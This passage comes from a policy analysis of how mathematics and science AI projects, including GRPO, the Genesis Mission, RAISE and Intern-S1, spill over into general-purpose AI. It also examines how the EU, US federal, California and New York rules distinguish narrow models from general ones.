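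No narrow model became general in these cases. An inspector who tested DeepSeekMath in February 2024 would have found a small model that was good at mathematics for its size and mediocre at most other things. Testing would not have revealed GRPO, because it was an algorithm the developers had used to train the model rather than something the model could do. AlphaProof would have looked just as harmless, because it could only prove theorems.

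Testing the general models would not have helped much either. An inspector could have seen from R1's scores that DeepSeek had made progress, but not that the algorithm came from a mathematics project. A faster kernel makes Gemini cheaper to train but needn't change its answers, so the evidence is in Google's code and computing bills.

An inspector could have learned about GRPO from the DeepSeekMath paper, but so could every other laboratory. A rule could require researchers to submit their methods for review before publishing them, but reviewers would have to guess which methods will matter for general models, and mathematicians would face something close to censorship. The rule would also miss any method that a laboratory used internally and never published.

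### Whether general laboratories would have found these methods anyway

Spillover matters much less if general laboratories would soon have found the same methods themselves. They probably would have found something that worked about as well as GRPO. Guo and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO on MATH problems, using a smaller DeepSeek model. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting, but came close to GRPO after they tuned that setting. PPO still required more computation because of the tuning and the extra network, so on this evidence GRPO's main contribution was to make training easier and use less computation.

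The comparison may understate GRPO's benefit for a model like R1. Guo and colleagues argue that the value model's task gets harder as answers get longer, because a model that revises its work may contradict the first half of its answer. They didn't test this on the full-sized model.

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists similar algorithms from several other groups, including two from the same year as GRPO. It also describes later refinements, one of which drops the division by the standard deviation because it introduces a bias. The exact formula in DeepSeekMath was therefore not essential. OpenAI had also found some way to train a general model to reason by the time it released o1, four months before R1.

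But finding the right method takes work, even for a strong laboratory. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the path from GRPO to R1 and notes that DeepSeek tried two other approaches early on and both failed. DeepSeek's previous reinforcement learning for reasoning had also depended on examples that were slow to collect. The working algorithm from the mathematics project may well have saved DeepSeek some months, though nobody has measured how many.

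The Olympiad results are a better test of whether AlphaProof was necessary. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models both reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison notes that they did so without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind didn't publish AlphaProof's methodology until that November, so OpenAI must have managed without the details, although it knew from the 2024 announcement that reinforcement learning on proofs had worked. That makes it hard to argue that general models needed AlphaProof to become good at mathematics.

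AlphaEvolve is a less clear case. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* lists three similar open-source systems that followed it. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, partly with models that anyone can download. All four came after Google's announcement, so they are good evidence that others can copy the idea quickly, but not that others would have had it themselves. Google already had reason to speed up Gemini without a science project, and its engineers had been optimising such kernels by hand.

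More generally, laboratories would probably have found these methods anyway, because software can check so many answers in mathematics. Even a company that cared only about building a better chatbot would have good reason to train it on mathematics, as DeepSeek did with R1.

This is reassuring about the past, when general laboratories were free to work on the same problems, but it would be much less reassuring under a pause. If governments stopped general AI development but let mathematicians keep training language models against proof checkers, the exempt projects would be among the few still looking for such methods. A successor to GRPO might take longer to appear, but it would come from exempt work, and anyone who broke the pause or waited for it to end could use it.

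A limit on training compute would make such a method less useful. GRPO raised DeepSeekMath's score on MATH by about 5 points, while reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME by 62 points. The tests and the training differed too much for a precise comparison, but Guo and colleagues credit much of R1's success to what its base model had already learned, and they recommend using plenty of computing power for reinforcement learning. A group with a good algorithm but only a small model would gain less from it. The limit would have less effect on large models that already exist, such as R1, which DeepSeek has made available for anyone to download.

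## Science programmes that build general-purpose models

DeepSeek and Google paid for their own work on mathematics. Governments also fund AI for science, and some of that money supports general-purpose models.

A science programme that builds a general-purpose model has drifted only if its purpose has changed. A laboratory that takes a ministry's money for materials research and spends it on a chatbot has changed the programme's scope. But if the laboratory announced beforehand that it aimed to improve both materials research and AI, a ministry that objects to either aim can refuse to fund it. The public may fund the same chatbot either way, so people who want to halt general AI have reason to care about both cases.

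Four questions help to tell a dual aim from a changed scope:

1. What did the founders say the programme was for?
2. Are its models general?
3. Who may reuse the models or the computers?
4. Does any rule limit the work to science?

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with the White House executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The Department of Energy runs it. Its stated purpose is to speed up the use of AI for scientific discovery, but improving AI was also part of the plan from the start. In the order, Trump writes of a race for global dominance in AI and promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization".

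The order requires the department to build a platform that joins federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and robotic laboratories. The platform will include foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) for particular scientific fields, and some of these could be nearly as narrow as AlphaFold. It will also include AI agents, which need broader skills to explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate research.

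The makers of general models take part directly. In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that industry partners have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, tokens and other help. Companies sell the use of language models by the token, so part of this contribution is the use of existing general models. Using a model doesn't make it more capable, but the companies could learn a lot from watching scientists use it if their agreements with the department let them keep the data.

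The projects the department itself funds look much narrower. It received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in the first year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes twelve of the more advanced ones. The University of Washington, for example, will develop tools for designing enzymes, and a team in San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold for training models. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer model of a fusion device.

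Two of the twelve come closer to general AI. Fermilab wants to design chips for extreme cold and radiation in minutes instead of months, and Argonne National Laboratory will use AI to write and speed up scientific software for supercomputers. If these methods also worked on ordinary chips and training code, they could make general models cheaper, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini.

Little would stop a company from using such a method elsewhere. MeriTalk reports that teams typically keep ownership of their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them. The order requires the department to vet users, protect data and follow export controls, but none of these requirements limits how general a model may be. The closest thing to a limit is the requirement that agencies use the platform for research that fits a list of national challenges. The list must cover fields such as biotechnology,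 fusion and semiconductors, and the Energy Secretary updates it every year.

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission has changed since it began, most visibly in its vocabulary. In July 2026, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) still described the work as AI-driven discovery. By October, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) used the phrase "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, but here it seems to be a new word for AI, since ExecutiveGov calls the models that will learn from RNA structures "SI models".

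The word "superintelligence" now also appears in accounts of the programme's origins. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the executive order as establishing an effort to harness superintelligence, though the term does not appear in the order. Someone who read only the later account could easily conclude that superintelligence was the aim from the start.

FedScoop reports that the goals have also grown to include doubling the productivity and impact of American research and development, along with several aims in quantum technology. The quantum aims extend a field that the order already named. The productivity goal is much broader, because the country's research spending presumably includes what AI companies spend on their own models. Programme director Darío Gil puts that spending at $1 trillion a year. A future director could cite the productivity goal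 to justify helping those companies, but there is no evidence that Gil has.

Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. If the reports are right, money for other research is going to AI for science. That would change the scope of those other programmes, but it wouldn't show that science money was going to general AI.

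Congress partly controls how far the programme can grow. FedScoop reports that both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would instead allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices.

### RAISE

The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) proposed RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, a "virtual institute" that would pool researchers, computers, data and money from across the continent. RAISE has had two aims from the beginning. Its "AI in science" strand helps scientists use AI, for instance through a materials science network that would share data, automated laboratories and models of materials. Its "science for AI" strand is research on AI itself, including a European Network of Frontier AI Labs. The Commission expects each strand to help the other,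 and wants RAISE to support AI systems beyond the current state of the art.

The funding for each strand is harder to determine. The table lists the main sums in the strategy, some of which belong to wider EU programmes.

| Item | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE pilot, 2026–27 | €108 million | No split between the strands |
| Access to AI "gigafactories" | Up to €600 million | Computing for scientists and startups |
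| AI in science, 2025 | About €0.7 billion | Part of €1.6 billion for all AI research |
| Nine networks of AI laboratories | Over €100 million | Research on AI |
| Large multimodal models | €70 million | Frontier AI |

The remaining €0.9 billion of the 2025 money covers every other kind of AI project, not just "science for AI". Most of the activities the Commission assigns to the pilot belong to AI in science, including doctoral training, work on datasets, laboratory automation and scientific foundation models. The pilot is therefore probably more focused on science than the description of RAISE as a whole suggests.

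AI gigafactories are large data centres for training and running both big AI models and scientific applications. The European Commission has promised scientists and startups dedicated access to them, and the same machines could train either a climate model or a chatbot.

RAISE was still at an early stage in late 2026. Euro-BioImaging (2026), a network of imaging facilities, describes a project, SCIANCE, that will coordinate AI-enabled research in five pilot areas, including fundamental physics. According to EUbusiness' *EU launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, research commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva promised at the launch that RAISE would "develop powerful AI models" as well as apply them. This matched the scope of the strategy published a month earlier.

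The strategy contains no rule confining the results to science, and the Commission wants new companies to profit from the work "both in materials and in AI technologies". The EU's AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research from its requirements, but this exemption doesn't stop researchers from building general models.

### Intern-S1

Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a general model on a large amount of scientific data and released it for free. In *Intern-S1*, Bai, Cai and colleagues (2025) call the model a "specialized generalist" and present it as a step towards AGI. They argue that open models had improved quickly in popular subjects such as mathematics and programming but had fallen behind in chemistry and materials science, where there is less text to learn from. They consider a model with these gaps not general enough.

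The team started with Qwen3-235B, a general language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and added components for images and for measurements over time, such as earthquake records. They then trained it on 5 trillion tokens of text, over half of it scientific. The true share may be lower, because human reviewers judged that only about half of the web pages kept by the team's filter for scientific content were on the intended subject. In a later stage with images, 30 billion of the 180 billion image-and-text tokens were scientific.

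This took less computing than building a general model from nothing. Intern-S1 has 241 billion parameters but uses only 28 billion of them for each token. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

6 × 28 billion × 5 trillion ≈ 8.4e23 FLOP.

That is less than a tenth of Aguirre's lower figure for the leading models of early 2025, and it leaves out Alibaba's original training of Qwen and the later reinforcement learning. A regulator who counted only the new training on text would therefore miss most of what made the model general.

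The reinforcement learning covered more than 1,000 kinds of task, including board games, codes, medical reasoning and ordinary conversation. GRPO-style algorithms were unstable on a model of this design, so the team adapted OREAL, which it had earlier developed for mathematical reasoning. This is another case of a method developed for mathematics being used to train a general model.

The table compares Intern-S1 with Qwen and with Intern-S1-Pro, a larger version that the laboratory released in February 2026. Bai and colleagues classify the first four tests as general, although one consists of science questions. A dash means the Pro paper gives no score.

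| Test | Qwen3-235B | Intern-S1 | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 82.2 | 83.5 | 86.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.1 | 77.3 | – |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 81.5 | 86.0 | 93.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 85.0 | 86.7 | – |
| Small molecules (SmolInstruct) | 28.7 | 51.0 | 74.8 |
| Chemistry (ChemBench) | 75.8 | 83.4 | – |
| Properties of materials (MatBench) | 52.1 | 75.0 | 72.8 |
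| Proteins (ProteinLMBench) | 59.8 | 63.1 | – |

Intern-S1 beat Qwen by an average of 14 points on the four science tests and 3.4 points on the general ones. The extra training therefore helped mostly with science, but it didn't make the model less general. We can't attribute the general gains to the scientific text, because nearly half the text was on other subjects and the reinforcement learning was broad.

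Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters and an improved ability to act as an agent. In *Intern-S1-Pro*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it on navigating phone and computer screens and on technical support for telecoms customers. It scored 80.9 on the support test, compared with 76.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 85.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) describes it only as a scientific model, which would give an official relying on that description no reason to expect that it is also a capable customer-service agent.

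The team also published engineering methods that other developers of large models could use. Intern-S1-Pro divides its parameters into sets called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. If some experts are much busier than others, the chips holding them can slow down the rest or run out of memory. Zou and colleagues spread the work evenly by choosing one expert from each of eight groups. With this and other changes, they made the model four times as large as Intern-S1 while losing only about 20% in training efficiency.

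Anyone can download the Intern-S1 models. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Intern-S1*, the project's code repository has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify and sell the code and doesn't limit them to scientific uses. The first paper on the model already states an ambition wider than science, so the programme didn't begin as purely scientific and widen later. The next model may have a slightly narrower emphasis. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview* describes a much smaller model, with 35 billion parameters, whose developers concentrated on harder and more varied scientific tasks.

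### Why the programmes want general models

The reasons for pursuing general AI differ between programmes. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes connecting federal data with the most advanced American AI to design experiments and speed up simulations. The European Commission expects one advance in AI to help many sciences at once. It also worries that researchers who lack computing power will come to depend on private, often foreign, models. That concern is a reason to build a European general model even if an American one would do the science just as well.

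Only the Shanghai team reports an experiment. Zou and colleagues compared Intern-S1-Pro with Biology-Instruction, a language model specialised in biology, on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. Both models were trained on the same biological data, though the team had rewritten it in more fluent language for Intern-S1-Pro. The general model scored higher on 17 tasks and averaged 52.5, compared with 39.2 for the specialist.

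Without two protein tasks, the general model's lead shrinks from 13 points to about 8. On one of those tasks, the specialist scored 2.6 and the general model 78.1. The specialist was far better at sorting RNA molecules into families, scoring 63.1 against 34.5.

The general model was also much larger, so the experiment doesn't show whether generality or size caused the improvement. Zou and colleagues credit both. A fairer test would compare it with a biology model of the same size trained without the general text, but that would be expensive, and a laboratory that also wants general AI has little reason to pay for it. The result still gives developers a practical reason to start from a general model, and Michaud and colleagues found the same with much smaller models. It provides little evidence about tools such as AlphaFold, which aren't language models.

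### Dual aims and changed scope

| | Genesis Mission | RAISE | Intern-S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Scientific discovery and American leadership in AI | Better science and better AI | Better science and a step towards AGI |
| General models? | Companies supply them; the 12 projects described above are for particular fields | Plans for both kinds | Yes |
| Who may reuse the work? | Vetted users share computers; teams usually own inventions | Scientists and startups share computers | Anyone |
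| Limit to science? | A list of challenges, but no limit on generality | None in the strategy | None in the licence |
| Change of scope? | Broader goals, but no known shift towards general AI | None known | None known |

None of the three programmes is a documented case of money approved for science going to general AI instead. Genesis comes closest, because its goals expanded after it began. The founders of the other two announced both scientific and general AI aims from the start, so an audit against their founding documents would find nothing wrong.

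An exemption for "AI-for-science programmes" would therefore cover general models from the start. Exempting individual projects would work better for Genesis, where a regulator could approve the enzyme tools and still restrict the companies' general models. RAISE would be harder to divide because its strands share computers, so someone would have to check what each user was training. Intern-S1 could not be divided at all, because the same model predicts the properties of materials and handles customer support.

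## How existing laws separate narrow models from general ones

Several laws already try to separate narrow models from general ones, but none of them bans general models. In the EU, the provider of a general model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. In California, and from January 2027 in New York, developers of the largest models have to publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. A company can save some work under these laws by calling its model narrow, but it would gain far more from the label under a ban. A definition that works well enough in these laws could therefore fail as an exemption from a ban.

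### The EU's test of ability

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by what it can do. The model has to display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market.

Article 2 of the Act contains a broader exclusion, which exempts AI systems and models from the whole Act if their developers built them and put them into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, adds that other AI systems stay covered even when researchers use them, so a chatbot isn't exempt just because a chemist uses it.

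A developer can't easily tell from the EU AI Act's definition whether its model counts as general, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model is probably general if its training took more than 1e23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because no other kind of output, in the Commission's view, allows such a wide range of abilities.

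The 1e23 threshold is roughly the amount of compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, the draft proposed 1e22. The Commission explains that several of its original reference models fell below 1e23, but it no longer considered them representative of what the Act should cover because academics and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. The higher threshold therefore excludes many small research models without requiring their developers to claim an exemption.

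The rule of thumb has exceptions in both directions. The Commission gives examples of models that took 1e24 FLOP to train, ten times the threshold, and still aren't general. A model that plays chess or forecasts the weather isn't general because it doesn't generate language, images or video. A model that transcribes speech does generate text, so it meets both parts of the rule, but the Commission wouldn't count it as general if transcription is all it does well. Wang and colleagues, who would rather regulate uses, object that compute thresholds can cover a harmless climate model and miss a dangerous model that took little compute. The Commission's examples address the first problem but not the second.

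The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They seem to be current, since DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* still includes them in a list of guidance that runs to July 2026. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that "significant generality" remains undefined. This matters most for unusual models, because the exceptions depend on that phrase and not on the number.

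### American tests of data and compute

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of certain models to report to the federal government on cybersecurity and safety testing. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* quotes the criteria that applied until the Commerce Secretary issued permanent ones. They covered any model trained with more than 1e26 operations, and any model trained with more than 1e23 operations on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences.

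The threshold for biology was a thousand times lower because of the risks of applying AI to biology. A narrow model could therefore face more scrutiny than a general one of the same size, which is the opposite of a science exemption. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, an archive of AI policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. None of the laws compared here replaces it with a similar federal test, but its wording is still useful for drafting an exemption.

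California combines compute with breadth. Under SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "foundation model" has to meet three conditions:

- Its developer trained it on "a broad data set".
- It is "designed for generality of output".
- It is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

SB 53's main duties apply only to developers of frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 1e26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law's definitions contain no exemption for science, and a system like AlphaFold doesn't need one because it is narrow and its training compute is far below the threshold.

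New York's original RAISE Act used a different test, which required both 1e26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state then amended the act, replacing much of the text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follow California's almost word for word.

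An earlier National Law Review summary includes the cost test and coverage of models produced by distillation, but neither appears in the amended definition of a frontier model. New York does have an explicit research exception. BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, describes it as covering accredited colleges and universities that conduct academic research, along with the Empire AI computing consortium.

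### How the four kinds of test can drift

These laws classify models by purpose, training data, compute and ability, often in combination. Under each criterion, a model can gradually move out of the category that the laws' drafters intended for it.

Purpose is the easiest criterion to change because the model itself can stay the same. A company can use the same model for protein research and customer service. Grant applications and contracts may show what the developers originally intended, but not how someone later uses the model. New York's exception partly avoids this problem because it also depends on who does the research, but officials would still have to decide what counts as academic research when a university works with a company.

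The word "sole" makes the EU's exclusion strict, but lawyers can dispute what it means. Suppose a drug company builds a model that suggests molecules and uses it only to find new medicines. The company could argue that this is solely scientific research, and a regulator could answer that the company built the model to make money from the medicines. If the company wins, the exclusion covers a great deal of commercial AI, but otherwise it may not cover much outside universities.

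Data is easier to check, because a developer should have records of what went into training. But when a rule covers only models trained "primarily" on biological data, a developer can lower the biological share by adding other data. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, took more than 1e23 operations to train, and its training data included protein databases. Epoch AI concludes that it probably fell outside the order's biology test because biological data wasn't the majority. Epoch AI also considers a general model trained with 1e25 operations on about ten trillion tokens. Its developer could include essentially all known protein sequences, about 7 billion, and biological data would still be in the minority.

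Compute leaves much less room for argument. Developers have to plan large training runs in advance, so they can usually estimate the total compute before training begins, and the Commission allows an error of 30%. But compute doesn't measure breadth, and the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality. (Proposed treaties also rely on compute thresholds, with more at stake.) A fixed threshold can also become outdated. Epoch AI found that the compute used for biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. At that rate, the successor to a model at a tenth of the threshold would cross it in little more than a year, even if the successor did nothing new.

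The rules for counting compute also miss methods that spread from science to general AI. To work out whether a general model exceeds the EU's higher threshold of 1e25 FLOP, a developer doesn't have to count exploratory research that led to a better training technique. Under such a rule, the compute used to invent GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm from DeepSeek's mathematics project, wouldn't count towards a general model that used it. That seems reasonable, since nobody could add up all the earlier research behind a model. When a small model is distilled from a larger one, the EU also leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, although it counts the compute used to generate private training data. A small model can therefore gain a good deal of ability from training that isn't counted in its own total.

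A test based on a model's abilities is closest to what lawmakers care about, but someone has to measure those abilities, and the test's wording can make the developer's intention matter again. California's law covers models "designed for generality of output". If a team designed a model for chemistry and it unexpectedly turned out to be good at many other things, its lawyers could argue that nobody designed it to be general. An anti-drift rule should catch this case. The EU's definition avoids this gap because it depends on the generality a model "displays".

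California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department has to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. But the definition of a foundation model, with its three conditions, isn't on the list for review, so the department may concentrate on the compute threshold and leave the conditions about breadth alone.

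### Five existing models under each law

Applying the tests to real models shows how much they disagree. The compute figures come from several sources:

- The ceiling for AlphaFold 2, the 2021 system, follows from the chips and training time that Jumper and colleagues reported.
- Epoch AI estimates the compute for xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model by researchers at Tsinghua University and the biotech company BioMap.
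- EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the protein model ESM3, has published a figure for its largest version.
- Breslow and colleagues give the figures for the DNA model Evo 2 and the language model Qwen3-14B.

The table applies each test as if it covered the developer, wherever it is based, and ignores the research exclusions.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | General-purpose in the EU? | Reportable under Order 14110? | Frontier model in California or New York? |
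|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Under 1e22 | No | No | No |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | About 6e23 | No | Yes | No |
| ESM3, largest version | About 1.1e24 | No | Probably | No |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.25e24 | Probably not | Yes, had the order still applied | No |
| Qwen3-14B | About 3.2e24 | Yes | No | No |

Evo 2 and Qwen3-14B took similar amounts of compute to train, but the EU's test and the American order classify them in opposite ways. The EU's test is meant to identify models that other companies might build into many products. The order's lower threshold was aimed at biological weapons and similar dangers, for which a DNA model matters more than a mid-sized chatbot. Each classification suits its test's purpose, so a drafter who borrowed either test for a science exemption would also adopt a judgment about which models are dangerous.

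Two of the entries are open to dispute. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 on protein structures and descriptions of what proteins do, as well as on sequences, so its lawyers could have questioned whether the data was "primarily" sequences. Evo 2 outputs strings of letters, and the Commission counts computer code as text, so someone might ask whether DNA is text too. It probably isn't, because the Commission singled out language for its use in holding conversations and explaining arguments, and Evo 2 can't do either with its letters.

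The California and New York laws cover none of the five models. Their threshold of 1e26 FLOP is about 30 times the compute used to train Qwen3-14B. That suits laws about the most extreme risks, but it would be nearly useless for separating narrow models from general ones, because a model can be general at a small fraction of that compute.

### Adding text to a protein model

Imagine a company that starts with a pure protein model and gradually adds text. The model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 1 trillion protein tokens, about the same as xTrimoPGLM-100B. At six operations per parameter per token, a rule of thumb that the Commission also uses, the training compute is

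6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 6e23 FLOP.

The company then adds short protein descriptions, biology papers, and finally ordinary web pages and computer code. In the last step, it builds a version with ten times as many parameters and trains it on twice as much data in the same proportions.

| What the company does | Protein share of tokens | Total compute (FLOP) | EU | Order 14110 | California and New York |
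|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trains on proteins only | 100% | 6e23 | Narrow | Covered | Not covered |
| 2. Adds 0.1 trillion tokens of protein descriptions | 91% | 6.6e23 | Probably narrow | Covered | Not covered |
| 3. Adds 0.9 trillion tokens of biology papers | 50% | 1.2e24 | Arguable | Arguable | Not covered |
| 4. Adds 8 trillion tokens of web text and code | 10% | 6e24 | General | Not covered | Not covered |
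| 5. Builds the larger version | 10% | 1.2e26 | General, with extra duties | Covered | Covered |

After step 2, the model can label a protein with a phrase such as "binds zinc". It generates text and exceeds 1e23 FLOP, so it meets the Commission's rule of thumb. But like the transcription model, which also writes text, it does only one kind of job, so the Commission would probably leave it out too.

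Step 3 is harder to classify. The model can now summarise papers, answer questions about cells and perhaps draft part of a grant application, which are different tasks but all concern biology. None of the Commission's examples is a language model confined to one field, so the company could plausibly argue either way. Many scientists would want this model, but a narrow exemption that stops at step 2 would cover only the protein tool that produces labels. It would have to include step 3 to protect a model that reads and writes text.

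The American order becomes uncertain at step 3 for a different reason. Proteins make up exactly half the tokens, but the company could also count records. If an average protein has 250 tokens, the protein data contains 4 billion records. If an average paper has 5,000 tokens, the trillion tokens of text contain only 200 million. About 95% of the records are then proteins, so a regulator worried about biology would prefer to count records, while the company would prefer tokens.

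The order no longer covers the model at step 4, even though the company hasn't removed any protein data. Adding web pages broadened the model and took it outside the biology test, while its total compute is still far below the general threshold of 1e26. Under EU rules, the model now falls into the general category. SB 53 would probably class it as a foundation model too, but it has used only 6% of the compute required for a frontier model.

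A drafter could repair the biology test by counting only the compute spent on biological sequences. That compute would be 6e23 in each of the first four steps, so adding text would not change the result. But the test would also cover some models that nobody thinks of as biological. A general model with a trillion parameters would pass 1e23 after about 17 billion protein tokens, less than 0.1% of the data in step 5. That may be acceptable if the aim is to find dangerous biological ability, but the test would do little to identify narrow models.

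The EU's exclusion for research could override every entry in the EU column. It would apply even to the step 5 model, despite that model's generality, if the company built it and put it into service solely for scientific research. The "sole purpose" test protects a kind of activity and doesn't limit how general a model used for that activity can be. The exclusion therefore leaves much more room for general AI development than a badly chosen threshold would.

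### Releasing a research model

The EU's exclusion stops applying once the company puts the model to other uses. Selling the step 4 model as a chatbot would clearly end the exclusion. The Commission also treats a model as placed on the market if the company uploads it to a public repository or uses it internally in a process that is essential to a service for customers. A drug company could therefore take on duties as the provider of a general model without giving anyone outside the company access to it.

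Free release can count too, but only "in the course of a commercial activity". A university that posts its model for other scientists might argue that its release isn't commercial, but a company that posts one to attract customers would have a weaker argument.

A research-only licence may help a laboratory show that its model is solely for research and so falls under the AI Act's research exclusion. But the licence also disqualifies the model from the lighter duties the Act sets for open-source models, because the Commission doesn't accept a licence as open-source if it restricts the model to research. If the laboratory's claim to the exclusion fails, the lighter duties won't apply either.

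California's law applies during research, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, even if it never releases the model. The company has to publish a report when it deploys the model, but giving the model to outsiders doesn't count as deployment if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate it. A company could share a science model with dozens of laboratories and call them all evaluators, though this would be harder to believe if the laboratories used it every day for their ordinary work.

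New York's definition also refers to whoever trained the model or initiated its training. If a university trained a frontier model under the academic exception and a company later took it over, officials would have to work out whether anyone had become responsible for it. This is mostly theoretical for now, since few universities could afford a training run of 1e26 FLOP.

### Modifying a model after training

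The Commission treats all later training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a developer can't escape its duties by calling a fine-tuned version a new model. When somebody else modifies a general model, the Commission's rule of thumb is that they become the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Their duties as provider then cover only the modification.

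Far less training than that threshold requires can change a model's abilities. A third of Qwen3-14B's training compute is about 1.1e24 FLOP, but Huan and colleagues made the model better at programming by training it on only about 47,000 mathematics problems. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the threshold today and says it is looking ahead to larger ones.

Even Intern-S1 might not have met the one-third threshold. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. The one that became Intern-S1 uses 22 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about 4.8e24 FLOP. Shanghai AI Laboratory added 8.4e23 FLOP of text training, about 18% of the original. The image training and reinforcement learning would raise that share, but it could easily have stayed below a third. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide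 that the model had changed significantly.

The one-third rule also assumes that the original model was general, so it doesn't directly cover a company that makes somebody else's protein model general by adding text. That company would presumably count as the developer of a new general model, which is sensible, but it would first have to recognise that the model had become general.

California also leaves part of this decision to developers. A frontier developer has to publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" model. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, have to explain in their safety plans how they decide what counts as substantial. A company that wanted to avoid reports could set a high threshold, although it would have to publish its criteria and follow them.

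The EU's AI Act presumes that general models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP carry systemic risks, and it applies a stronger procedure to them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training starts. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies, but it must supply the evidence. If the Commission agrees and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify it again, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

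A science exemption could work in much the same way, requiring the developer to apply, provide evidence and report changes. Currently, though, a developer that decides its own model is too narrow to count as general-purpose doesn't have to ask the Commission or tell it about later changes. If the model slowly becomes general, the Commission may not find out until somebody complains.

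## Measuring whether a model has stayed narrow

If a developer is legally expected to notice that its own model has become general, someone must be able to measure the model's breadth. Researchers have built several measures that could help, though mostly for other purposes. Some are based on a common factor behind the scores of many models. Others measure how evenly a model performs on tasks of different difficulty, or how quickly it learns a new field with further training.

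An invented example makes it easier to compare them. A company has a language model that is good at chemistry and poor at everything else. It then trains the model further, using general text and more reinforcement learning. The scores are the percentages of questions answered correctly on tests where guessing would score close to zero.

| Field | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
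| Chemistry | 80 | 85 |
| Law | 10 | 50 |
| Programming | 15 | 60 |
| History | 10 | 45 |
| Economics | 10 | 50 |

The company could truthfully announce a five-point improvement in chemistry and say nothing about the other four fields.

### The common factor in test scores

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a single number can summarise much of their performance. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used this fact to check claims about AI safety, out of concern that companies could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. A company might similarly present a general model as a science tool.

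They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including mathematics problems, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles. They rescaled each test so that the models' average was 0 and the variance was 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighting of the tests along which the models differed most. If *z*ₖ is a model's rescaled score on test *k* and *w*ₖ is the weight of that test, the model's general score is

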